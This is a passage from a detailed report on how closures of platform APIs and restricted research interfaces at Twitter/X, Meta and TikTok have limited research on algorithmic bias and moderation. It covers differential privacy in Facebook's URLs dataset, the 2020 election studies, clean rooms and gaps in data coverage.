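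These losses came before the closure, which then made even this kind of check expensive. At X's current price of half a cent per post, fetching Kim's violent tweets again would cost up to $1,080. Kim's software selected those tweets from more than 300 million, and a researcher would need the larger set to find out whether the software had overlooked violence against some groups. Even if the larger set's IDs were public, fetching it would cost $1.5 million and take more than eight years under X's monthly cap.

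Twitter's own Compliance API kept a far better record of moderation, logging each deletion, suspension and withheld post with its time (Bastos, 2025, *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs*). Researchers could have used this log to compare how often and how quickly Twitter suspended the accounts of different groups. But outside researchers had access only briefly, during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the 2023 paywall was not the only cause of its loss.

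In *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in Computational Social Science*, Matias, Waldrip and Lazer (2026) examined papers on technology platforms from three general scientific journals and judged that only 26% could be replicated today. Another 34% relied on special arrangements with companies, so nobody can repeat them without permission. Papers that used APIs, scraping or nonprofit platforms were much easier to replicate. Twitter's in-house study of political amplification shows the access problem for research on bias, since it relied on exposure records that outsiders didn't have.

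### Questions that fit the remaining data

Before the paywall, researchers were tracking whether abuse of particular groups rose after Musk bought Twitter. According to CJR, antisemitic content rose by 61% in two weeks. Lukito said the paywall had hampered much of this work, because the $100 plan gave researchers so few posts that they were looking for a "needle in a haystack".

Suppose one post in a thousand is antisemitic. A random sample of 10,000 posts, the plan's monthly limit, would contain about ten such posts before a 61% rise and 16 after it. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Ten million posts, the old allowance, would contain about 10,000 before and 16,100 after. To test whether moderation favours some groups, a researcher would also have to compare antisemitic posts with, say, anti-Black or homophobic ones, which are about as rare. Searching for slurs would find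 more abuse within the same limit, but it would miss coded abuse and wouldn't show how common abuse is.

The 2025 German election shows how the available data can narrow a research question. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked X under EU law for data on online reactions to the election. X refused after weeks of correspondence without giving a clear legal basis, according to *Why Commercial Tools Can Scrape Social Media But Researchers Can't* (Silverman, 2025). Prama and colleagues could still study X's feed during the campaign by using test accounts, which didn't need X's approval, but they saw the feed through only two accounts.

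Researchers can get data that is no longer open by working with a company, but this may influence what they study. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently been funded by, worked for or collaborated with staff at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm caused by the platforms. There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics, although each received about half as many citations.

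Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't settle whether companies steer researchers towards studying users' behaviour or simply support people who were already interested in it. The share of papers with industry ties began to rise in 2020, two years after Facebook's lockdown, but their data can't show that the lockdown caused the rise.

Words related to harm appeared in 6.2% of ICWSM contributions from 2007 to 2011 and 38.1% of those from 2022 to 2026, which is some evidence that researchers haven't abandoned awkward questions. However, Saha and Chandrasekharan's category of harm-related words includes misinformation, so it doesn't distinguish research on what users do from research on what algorithms do.

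### Who lost most

People with enough money can still monitor social media despite the closures. Silverman, who co-founded CrowdTangle, counts more than 250 commercial monitoring tools, with prices from about $500 to $8,000 a month. Companies can treat that as an ordinary expense, but most academics and civil society groups can't afford it. Buyers also can't audit the results.

Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (*Post-Post-API Age*, 2025) collected 180 survey responses, then interviewed 19 researchers between October 2024 and February 2025. They conclude that barriers to data access have worsened inequalities between researchers with different institutions, regions and budgets. But 18 interviewees worked in the EU or the United States and one in Latin America, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the world.

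For *The World's Growing Information Black Box*, Faust and Arnaudo (2025) surveyed fact-checkers, activists and other civil society researchers, whom academic surveys often miss. Both were working for the National Democratic Institute, a US nonprofit that supports democracy abroad. Only 28 people replied, but they came from every region of the world, and three-quarters said research on platforms had become harder. Ten employees of a civic technology group in Iraq had used CrowdTangle, but only one got access to Meta's replacement. Applicants for the replacement need approval from an ethics board, which universities have and most civil society groups don't. A respondent who studied elections in Uganda regretted spending grant money on data instead of analysis.

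Faust and Arnaudo point out that fact-checkers also have less time than academics. An academic might follow a moderation policy for a year, while a fact-checker may have only the weeks before a local election. Journalists lost CrowdTangle too, and Lukito stressed that the closure of Twitter's API had hit journalists and civil society as well as universities. Students also have deadlines, and Akin Unver, a computational social scientist in Turkey, told Research Professional News that the price changes had "messed up entire master's theses" as well as doctoral work.

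NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, produced the best comparison between countries. It assessed 15 platforms in Brazil, the UK and the EU between October and December 2025. Pairs of researchers scored each platform's tools from 0 to 100, testing them directly where they could. For users' posts, three-quarters of the score depended on whether the platform had an API, whether it covered all public content, whether it was free and whether people could extract data without programming. Tools open only to approved researchers earned half marks. The remaining quarter covered details such as documentation and accuracy.

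Santini, Leal and colleagues, who worked on the index, report that Brazil had the lowest overall scores for both ads and users' posts, while the EU often had the highest. On the index's six-level scale, Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of ads on its platforms, got the top classification in the UK but was two levels lower, at "Deficient", in Brazil. Researchers in Brazil can extract data in bulk only for ads that advertisers themselves label as political or social. They must browse all other ads one by one, including the kind of job ads in which Ali and colleagues found skewed delivery. TikTok offers its research API in the EU, the UK and the United States, but not in Brazil.

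Better rules don't always bring more data. In late 2025, Meta responded to a new regulation by ending political ads in the EU and removing old ones from its EU archive. NetLab's scores measure what a tool offers, but researchers may still be unable to get access to it.

The closures deepened an existing geographic imbalance in research. Ozkula and colleagues found in 2020 that, apart from work on the Arab Spring, few studies of digital activism looked beyond the West. Özkula and Reilly reviewed 315 articles in *Where is the Global South?* (2024) and found that most still concentrated on the Global North. Language and funding probably contribute to that imbalance, so restoring the old APIs wouldn't remove it.

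### How much the closures caused

The survey, the paper counts and the abandoned tools all suggest that the API changes reduced Twitter research, and survey respondents themselves named the changes as a reason. But nobody has compared Twitter research with what would have happened had the API stayed open. Murtfeldt and colleagues counted only studies of Twitter, so their figures can't show how much of the fall came from a general shift in researchers' interests. Those interests certainly did shift. Explicit references to generative AI rose from 14.3% of ICWSM contributions in 2024 to 32.8% in 2026, and some of those researchers might have left Twitter anyway.

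The people documenting the damage also have a stake in it. Lukito helped run the 2023 survey and co-wrote *Post-Post-API Age*, and West co-wrote both *RIP Twitter API* and the study of industry ties. Their involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the sources are less independent of one another than the list of titles suggests.

Other errors instead understate the loss. Nobody reports a project they never began, so a doctoral student who chose another subject in 2024 appears in neither the survey nor the paper counts. There is even less evidence about the effects of Facebook's earlier restrictions, in 2018. *Where Have All the Data Gone?* (2021) concludes that they "significantly undermined multiple lines of research", but there is no count of the affected projects like the Reuters tally.

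Some research continued with different methods. Milli and colleagues used Twitter's API to collect the chronological timeline, which they compared with the ranked one, in February 2023, the month the company announced the end of free access. By November 2024, Morosini and colleagues could make a similar comparison using automated accounts. Research on ranking had always needed data from outside the API, so it lost less than research on moderation, which needs large numbers of posts collected before the platform removes them.

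## Can partnerships with the companies replace open access?

The companies hold the inventory and exposure records that the open APIs never supplied, and they can leave some users' feeds unranked for comparison. They have sometimes used this access to study their own systems and have occasionally let outside academics take part.

### Studies by the companies' own researchers

Facebook published an early study of this kind in 2015. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, followed political news from the people who shared it to the people who clicked on it. It covered 10.1 million US users who stated their politics on their profiles, and 226,000 news stories they shared between July 2014 and January 2015. The researchers classed each story as liberal or conservative by the average politics of the people who shared it, then worked out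 how much of the news came from the opposite side at each stage. They gave the figures in a summary for Facebook's website, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015).

| News from the opposite side, as a share of all political news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If random users had shared it | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Appeared in the user's feed | 22% | 33% |
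| Clicked on by the user | 20% | 29% |

People's friendships had by far the largest effect on their exposure to opposing views. Ranking made liberals 8% less likely to see a friend's story from the opposite side than one from their own side, and conservatives 5% less likely. Once a story was in the feed, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it came from the other side, and conservatives 17% less likely. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did. That is true of the conservatives, but among liberals ranking had a larger effect than clicking. The two effects are also hard to separate, because Facebook's ranking partly depended on which sites a user had clicked on before.

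"Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook" (2015) measured how much news from the other political side users saw. It covered only users who stated their politics, 9% of those in the US, so the results may not hold for the rest. The researchers worked for Facebook and wrote that the company placed no restrictions on them beyond its data policy and ethics review. They published their analysis code and aggregate figures, but not the records of the 3.8 billion times users could have seen a story and the 903 million times they did. Outsiders can check the calculations but can't find out whether classifying the news differently would change the results.

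Twitter had an even more useful resource for research on ranking, a control group that never saw a ranked feed. When it introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. Huszár and colleagues compared them with a sample of 4% of the other users. For each group of politicians, they calculated the share of users in each sample who saw at least one of the group's tweets. An amplification of 0% means that this share was the same in both samples, and 100% means that it was twice as large in the ranked sample.

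The study measured amplification for 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada (167% amplification for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and the UK (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

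However, the researchers found no link between party and amplification when they scored each politician separately. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 users to 200. Party A's politicians reach the same 100 users on the chronological feed but separate groups of 200 on the ranked one, so the party's reach rises from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. Party B's politicians have separate audiences on both feeds, so its reach rises from 200 to 400, an amplification of 100%. An outside researcher with only average figures for each politician would have missed the difference between the parties.

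The results also depended on how news outlets were labeled. When Huszár and colleagues sorted US outlets using ratings from AllSides, a company that rates media bias, the algorithm amplified partisan outlets on both sides more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. When they used ratings from a rival, Ad Fontes Media, amplification of the partisan left was unusually low.

The comparison probably understates the effect of ranking, since users with chronological feeds still saw posts that users with ranked feeds had chosen to share. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm kept changing. And the researchers couldn't say why ranking benefited the right more. Still, outsiders can't recreate a group that has never had a ranked feed. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues could only switch existing X users between feeds,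 after ranking had had years to influence whom those users followed.

Twitter published a result that was awkward for the company, so in-house research isn't necessarily publicity. But a company decides which of its studies to publish, and outsiders can't know how many it withheld.

### Social Science One

In April 2018, the month of its lockdown, Facebook began its first large attempt to share such data with outsiders, and Zuckerberg told Congress about the plan. King and Persily's partnership, Social Science One, also included the Social Science Research Council and eight foundations. Under its rules, academics would choose which research teams got the data, and Facebook could not veto the teams or their findings.

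The first big release came in February 2020. King and Persily wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected it to take two months, but it took twenty. Most of that time went on negotiations with Facebook, which sometimes argued that EU privacy law and the company's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission barred researchers from analysing data about individuals, even without names. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that they would not have to pay if a regulator sided with Facebook.

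The partners first planned to use k-anonymity, which means releasing only figures that cover at least a set number of people. Privacy specialists objected that this guarantees little, as Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) recount in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*. The partners then chose differential privacy, which adds measured random noise to statistics to keep anyone from inferring a single person's data.

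The resulting URLs data set covered 38 million web addresses that users had publicly shared about 100 times or more since January 2017. For each address, it gave the number of people who viewed, clicked on, liked, shared or commented on it, by month, country, age group and gender. It also broke down the US figures by political leaning, which Facebook estimated. Researchers had to analyse the data in a clean room, a computing environment that the platform controls and that data can't be taken out of.

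King and Persily wrote that no internet company had given academics this kind of exposure data before. The data was still far from enough to measure amplification because it contained no inventory, individual feeds or information about race. A researcher could learn that older users saw a story more often than younger ones, but not whether this was because of ranking or because their friends had shared it more.

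### How differential privacy works

Exact totals can reveal what one person did. If a table shows how many men over 65 in a small country viewed a link to an HIV clinic, someone who knows what all but one of them did could work out from the total whether the last man viewed it. Adding a random number to the total removes that certainty.

The formal definition compares two versions of the data, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them leaves out a single person's records. M is the procedure that turns the data into published figures. The procedure is differentially private if, for any set of possible results S,

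Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's records can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Smaller values give more privacy but require more noise. Karrer, Kifer and colleagues calculate in *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (2022) that the noise on the URLs data set's view counts gives ε = 0.349 and δ = 0.00001. Since e^0.349 is about 1.42, including a person's records can make any result at most about 1.42 times as likely, apart from the exceptions δ allows.

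Facebook protected the view counts in four steps:

1. It counted each user at most once in each row, where a row is, for example, the views of one link by US women aged 25 to 34 with a given political leaning in one month. One person can therefore change a row's count by only one.
2. It decided how much of a person's activity to hide. Hiding one view would have needed very little noise. But a user who viewed thousands of links appears in thousands of rows, and someone could combine them. Facebook chose enough noise to cover the whole record of a very active user, one at the 99th percentile, who had contributed 51,914 views.
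3. It set the size of the noise. Changing 51,914 counts by one each has a combined effect of √51,914, or about 228. Facebook used noise with a standard deviation of 2,228, roughly ten times as much.
4. It added a separate random draw to every row, including rows where the true count was zero, and published the results uncorrected. Some links therefore have negative views.

Kifer and colleagues, most of whom advised Facebook on privacy, call this a compromise because the formal guarantee covers individual actions, and the most active 1% of users get weaker protection for their whole record.

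### What the noise does to research on bias

The noise is the same size whether the true count is large or small.

| True number of views in a row | Range for 95% of published figures | Noise (standard deviation) compared with the true count |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,600 to 54,400 | 4.5% |
| 5,000 | 600 to 9,400 | 45% |
| 200 | −4,200 to 4,600 | 11 times as large |

Noise with a standard deviation of 2,228 barely affects a count of 50,000, but it gives a count of 200 a 46% chance of coming out negative. This is a serious problem for studying bias, which often means comparing small groups. Suppose 400 men and 200 women in some age group viewed a link. The true difference is 200, but the noise on the difference has a standard deviation of about 3,150 (2,228 × √2). A researcher would need around 1,000 links with the same skew before the average difference stood out from the noise, and even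 then could not draw conclusions about any single link.

Adding rows together is of limited help because their noise accumulates. In the first release, each link had 3,906 rows for the US alone, one for every combination of month, age, gender and political leaning. Their total has noise of about 139,000 views, so 50,000 real views could not be distinguished from noise. Even the total for a single month, which has 126 rows, has noise of about 25,000 views. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* therefore advises researchers to drop the months when a link probably had no views, since most activity comes within a month of the first post.

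Evans and King (2022) warn in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* that ignoring the noise can also make a relationship look weaker or stronger than it is, or even reverse its direction. Their correction removes the bias from averages and linear regressions but widens the margins of error. King and Persily likened the corrected data to a large sample instead of the whole population, but conceded that the protections hide small groups and may make some valid questions impossible to answer.

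Researchers have mostly responded by studying content with large audiences. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) kept only the 1% of web domains with the most US views, partly because smaller ones offered little usable signal. This left 1,231 news sites. They found two points between 2017 and 2020 when the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives clicked on widened and the quality of the news fell. Both roughly coincided with known changes to Facebook's ranking in 2018 and 2020. But overall engagement rose after the first change and fell after the second, and Facebook hadn't disclosed enough about either for the researchers to tell whether ranking was responsible. The second change also coincided with the start of the pandemic.

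### Half the American users were missing

In September 2021, 19 months after the release, researchers learned that the US data was wrong. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), Facebook had accidentally left out users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* reported that Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed the problem when he compared the data set with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* reproduces King's statement that dozens of papers had relied on the data. Facebook called the omission a technical error and apologised.

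Researchers said they had lost months of work, and one suspected sabotage, The Independent reported. The error made Facebook look worse, which is some evidence against sabotage. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) had published an analysis of the flawed data weeks before the announcement. When they re-ran it on the corrected data, the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%.

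Even the corrected 7% was almost three times the 2.5% that Allen and colleagues found in a representative data set from the audience-measurement company Nielsen. The threshold of 100 public shares caused the gap. People who see a fake story are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other stories, so a data set limited to widely shared links overrepresents fake stories. As in Giglietto's case, researchers found the flaw only because they had other data to compare with the platform's.

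### The US 2020 election study

King and Persily also helped start a more ambitious project. They recommended Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University to Facebook, and the two put together a team of 17 academics, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes*. They agreed in advance that they could publish whatever they found. Tucker told the Bloomberg reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that none of them took money from Facebook, which he called crucial to their independence. The academics, however, depended on the company's staff to build the experiments into the platform and process the raw data.

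The experiments changed the feeds of consenting users around the 2020 election. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December. It involved roughly 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Two others each involved about 23,000 people. One removed reshared posts from the feeds of some Facebook users, and the other cut how much users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

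The changes made a large difference to what people saw. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. But none of the three experiments measurably changed political polarisation. Removing reshared posts reduced people's political knowledge, according to the project's independent observer, whom Meta quoted in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

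A fourth paper, by Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues, is the most relevant to bias. It used aggregate data on 208 million US Facebook users to compare the political news they could have seen, did see and engaged with. The news of liberals and conservatives differed more at each stage, and conservatives were more isolated. The 2015 study also found that ranking reduced exposure to the other side, but only slightly, and it attributed more of the reduction to users' choices.

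Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the results as further evidence that key features of the company's platforms don't by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press reported that several of the academics objected. Officials at the journal *Science* also felt that Meta was overstating some findings. *Science* ran the papers under the headline "Wired to Split" and refused Meta's request to add a question mark, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

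The argument about polarisation is largely irrelevant to research on bias, because an algorithm can show one side's posts much more often than the other's without changing anybody's opinions in three months. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics' own announcement, described the algorithms as extremely influential in what people experience on the platforms.

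More papers followed, including two listed by Tech Policy Press. In the first, published in May 2024, about 35,000 people deactivated Facebook or Instagram, some of them for the six weeks before the election, with almost no effect on polarisation. In the second, published in December 2024, researchers traced about a billion reshared posts and found that misinformation spread mainly from user to user, while other posts spread mainly through Pages. They thought this probably reflected a gap in enforcement, since Facebook's moderation rules mostly targeted Pages and groups. Outsiders could not have produced this rare evidence about how moderation treats different kinds of account. In 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that removing political ads from people's feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on their knowledge, polarisation or turnout. The researchers did not test whether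 ads reached different groups fairly.

### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor, served as the project's observer throughout. In *Science*, he called the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy. But he concluded that the project was not a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta. He also discussed this conclusion in an interview with Tech Policy Press.

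His objection is about who controls the conditions of research, and a later dispute showed why that control matters. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the ranked one, but their paper didn't mention that Meta had altered the ranked feed partway through.

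To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used the URLs data set, which covered the same period. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months. Those dates included 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

In a rough calculation, if the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% on 51 of the 91 days, it would have been about 68 without them, and the gap would have been 32% instead of 41%. Even if the changes had applied on every day of the experiment, a gap of 22% would remain. Ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, though by less than the paper suggested.

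This estimate could be too high or too low. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources that had repeatedly shared misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of false election stories could have affected their 24%. They couldn't look up what Meta had changed and when, because the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

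Guess and colleagues did acknowledge in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their comparison was also a fair test of the feed Facebook was running at the time, because they had assigned users to the two feeds at random. But readers took it as evidence about Facebook's normal feed, and had no way to know that this one was unusual. Fraxanet and colleagues note that the argument continued in letters published beneath the paper on *Science*'s website.

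Bagchi and colleagues note that academics register their plans before an experiment but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed during the study. They don't accuse Meta of doing this, and the election is enough to explain the emergency changes. Tech Policy Press argued that the changes also showed Meta could reduce untrustworthy content whenever it chose to.

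The political scientist Kevin Munger has criticised the project on different grounds. According to Giglietto's *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, he argues that platforms change too fast for anyone to repeat such experiments, so precise results from 2020 may not be much of a guide to later years. Munger wants regulators to require platforms to measure and disclose their own effects. Disclosure would then be a legal duty and would not depend on the company's permission, but outsiders would still need some independent data to check it.

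Partnerships also end when the company loses interest. Tech Policy Press reported that Meta had no equivalent project for the 2024 election. Meta did announce a pilot that year with the Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, to share some data for research on well-being. Bagchi and colleagues had used the URLs data set to check Meta's other partnership. In September 2024, they wrote that Facebook hadn't updated the data set since 2022.

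## What do the platforms' research interfaces leave out?

Partnerships gave a few teams data that nobody else could get. Since 2023, Meta and TikTok have also run research APIs, which give any researcher who meets the company's conditions access to public posts. An EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), now requires the largest platforms to offer this kind of access. These interfaces are the closest thing to a replacement for the old APIs and CrowdTangle, but they omit some public posts and much of the information attached to the rest.

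### Getting into the Meta Content Library

The Meta Content Library is a database of public posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Researchers can search it through a website or, for larger jobs, an API. According to Meta's *Data dictionary*, it covers posts on Facebook Pages, groups and events, and posts by personal profiles that are verified or have at least 100 followers. It also includes Marketplace listings and the past 30 days of updates from larger WhatsApp channels.

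Applicants must work for a university or for a non-profit body whose main activity is research. Meta's *Get access* explains that the Secure Data Access Center (CASD), a French organisation, reviews each application independently. The review takes two to three weeks, and Meta's own processing usually takes another two to three. CASD considers collaborators only after it has approved the lead researcher, so a whole team could need two or three months to get access.

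The API works only inside a clean room. Meta's *Secure computing platforms* compares the two available, and each team must choose one. Meta runs one, free of charge. The University of Michigan runs the other, which since January 2026 has cost each team $371 a month, plus $1,000 to set up a new project. In both, researchers write code to query the data but can't take the posts out. Michigan's staff check every result before releasing it. Meta's automated check lets out code and charts but not tables or summary statistics, although the company planned to add a fuller review in early 2026.

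Each researcher can retrieve 500,000 records in any seven days, plus another 500,000 comments. That is about 2.2 million posts a month, roughly a fifth of what Twitter's academic tier allowed, though a team of five could collect five times as much. The comment allowance runs out faster. One post that Bekavac and Mayer collected had about 3.2 million comments, which would take one researcher more than six weeks to retrieve. Bekavac and Mayer also report a limit of 1,000 queries a week, but according to Meta's *Rate limiting and query budgeting*, that limit applies only to queries that return photos or videos in an outside clean room. Other searches can run at up to 60 a minute.

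Researchers must also delete data. Meta's clean room automatically deletes researchers' results and files on the first of every month. Every 180 days, Michigan's users must delete posts that are no longer in the Library and certify that they have done so. Meta exempts approved projects on "systemic risks" in the EU, the DSA's term for broad dangers such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. A study of moderation during a German election could therefore keep its data, but a similar study of a Brazilian election probably could not.

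### Working inside a clean room

*The Challenges of Working with Platform Data from Clean Room Environments* (Bruns and Vodden, 2026) reports that users of the Michigan clean room at first had to connect to a virtual Windows machine, then from there to a virtual Linux machine, where they could open a programming notebook. This setup was exceptionally slow from outside the United States. Meta's newer clean room opens in a browser and is much easier to use, but its monthly deletions obstruct studies that follow a topic over time.

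Clean rooms are also poorly suited to studies that need people to judge posts. To find out whether moderators leave up more abuse of one group than another, for example, people usually have to read a sample of posts and judge each one. A researcher would normally export the sample, give it to several readers and load their judgments back in. Clean rooms generally don't allow either transfer, and they lack spreadsheets and the standard software for labeling text by hand. Researchers can't use a commercial language model instead, because clean rooms have no connection to the open web, but they can install open models that fit in the memory they are given.

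The rules on combining data are a bigger obstacle to research on bias. Meta forbids linking its data to outside data without written approval, and TikTok forbids it at the level of the user or device. A team therefore can't use public voter records to learn the race or party of people who post, as several advertising audits have done for people who saw ads. Meta also replaces each post's ID with one of its own, so if a volunteer recorded what Instagram showed them, a researcher couldn't simply look those posts up in the Library.

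Comparing platforms is difficult because researchers can't move data from one clean room to another. Bruns and Vodden conclude that researchers can compare only the final summary figures, and they expect the extra work to favour well-funded teams.

### What TikTok and X offer

TikTok's Research API lets approved academics make 1,000 requests a day for up to 100,000 records in total. It includes public accounts of any size but excludes users under 18. Civil society groups can't use the API, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Overview of Platform Data Access Mechanisms (2025)*. They must work in a clean room where TikTok audits every script, blocks downloads and releases only aggregated results. The organisation, a pro-democracy nonprofit that itself uses these tools, compared access at seven companies and services and found that only TikTok separated researchers by affiliation.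 An academic and a campaign group studying the same question about hate speech could therefore get data of different quality.

X has no research API. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) notes that the company announced one in January 2024 but had given no launch date by December. Anyone can buy posts through X's ordinary API. Researchers can also apply for access under the DSA, but X publishes no timetable for decisions, and in Democracy Reporting International's experience a decision can take more than eight months.

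The contracts that researchers sign also differ:

| Platform | Deleting data | Showing work to the company before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Monthly or every 180 days, depending on the clean room, with an exemption for EU systemic-risk projects | Disputed |
| TikTok | Refresh the data every 30 days and delete posts that are no longer available | Seven days for TikTok to check for privacy risks |
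| LinkedIn | Within 10 days | A courtesy copy five business days before sharing |
| X | Within 24 hours of a written request | No requirement reported |

Democracy Reporting International reads the wording of Meta's contract as requiring researchers to submit drafts for review, but Meta states that it will not ask to see manuscripts based only on the Content Library.

YouTube shows that looser terms are possible. Anyone with an account can use its ordinary API, and Google also lets approved researchers scrape a limited amount of public data.

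### What advertising archives contain

Most large platforms also publish an archive of the ads they carry. NetLab UFRJ's *Materials & Methods* lists archives for 10 of the 15 platforms in its index, including Meta's Ad Library, Google's Ads Transparency Center, TikTok's Commercial Content Library and X's Ads Repository. Bluesky, Discord, Kwai, Reddit and Telegram have none. EU law requires the largest platforms' archives to show each ad, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting choices and how many people it reached.

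Archives are good for finding out which ads ran and who placed them. In the EU and the UK, Meta's archive covers every type of ad from the past year (NetLab UFRJ's *Threads*). A researcher could collect all the job ads that mention warehouse work and check how many of the advertisers excluded older people.

Ad delivery is harder to test this way. Suppose 70% of the people who saw a job ad were men. If the archive shows the targeting, a researcher can check whether the advertiser aimed at men. But the archive doesn't record who was eligible to see the ad or what happened in the auction, so the researcher can't tell whether rival advertisers or the platform's predictions caused the skew. Ali and colleagues could investigate this only because they bought the ads themselves.

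### Checking the interfaces against real feeds

Bekavac and Mayer tested how much of users' feeds the research interfaces supply. They ran two automated accounts. One scrolled Instagram's Explore feed from 16 July to 6 November 2024, in the run-up to the US presidential election. The other scrolled TikTok's For You feed from 8 January to 25 February 2025, around the German federal election. Both followed political accounts and posed as adult men in Switzerland. A language model scored each post's relevance to the election, and the accounts liked high-scoring posts.

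The accounts collected over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours. Their software saved everything the platform sent to the browser, so later deletions couldn't affect the record. Both feeds recommend only public posts, so an interface for public content should in principle contain all the posts collected.

The researchers looked for the posts in the research interfaces between March and June 2025. TikTok's API accepts a video's ID, which made the search simple. For Instagram, they had to find each account by name, then search its posts for the right caption and date. They checked by hand 79 posts without captions and 35 whose captions matched those of other posts.

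Researchers could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts through the platforms' research interfaces. The interfaces supplied 17% of the metadata fields that TikTok sent to the browser and 42% of those that Instagram sent. The metadata percentages rest on much less evidence than the retrieval percentages. Instagram's comes from a single post, and TikTok's from another team's count in July 2023, when the API returned 32 fields and the website 186. Both also give every field equal weight, although many are of no use to research.

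The 50% figure for Instagram is based on an older rule. While the test account was scrolling, Meta's Library included personal accounts only if they were verified or had at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold twice, and Bekavac and Mayer calculated what share of the Instagram posts in their sample came from accounts above each threshold. The dates in this table come from Meta's changelog.

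| Minimum followers | In force from | Share of the posts from accounts that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | April 2024 | 50.65% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 88.55% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 97.53% |

These figures could be too high or too low. The Library also lacks posts that users or moderators have deleted, so true coverage today is probably below 97.53%. But Meta has let researchers view posts from business and creator accounts of any size, and the calculation appears to apply the threshold to every account, so the old rule may have hidden fewer than half of the posts. All the figures also come from one account's feed, which showed a lot of US politics.

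Lowering the threshold was still an improvement for research on bias. Recommender systems often promote posts from small accounts, and a follower threshold hides these posts most in small countries and minority communities, where even prominent people have modest followings. Meta gave a similar reason for the change in 2024, saying it would help research in places with smaller populations.

### Posts that disappear

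TikTok has no follower threshold, so something else must explain why a quarter of its posts were missing. Bekavac and Mayer checked which of the TikTok posts were still online. On 17 February 2025, 82.27% were, and by 4 March this had fallen to 76.66%, close to the 75% that the researchers could retrieve. Probably, then, most of the missing posts were no longer on TikTok, and few were still online but withheld by the API.

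This creates survivorship bias, an error that arises when a researcher can study only the cases that lasted. The posts that disappeared weren't a random sample. At the last check, 53.57% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79.15% of the others. Suppose a user's feed had 1,000 posts, 200 of them political, and a researcher tried to reconstruct it a few weeks later:

| | Posts shown | Still online weeks later |
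|---|---|---|
| Political | 200 | 107 |
| Other | 800 | 633 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 |
| Political share | 20% | 14.5% |

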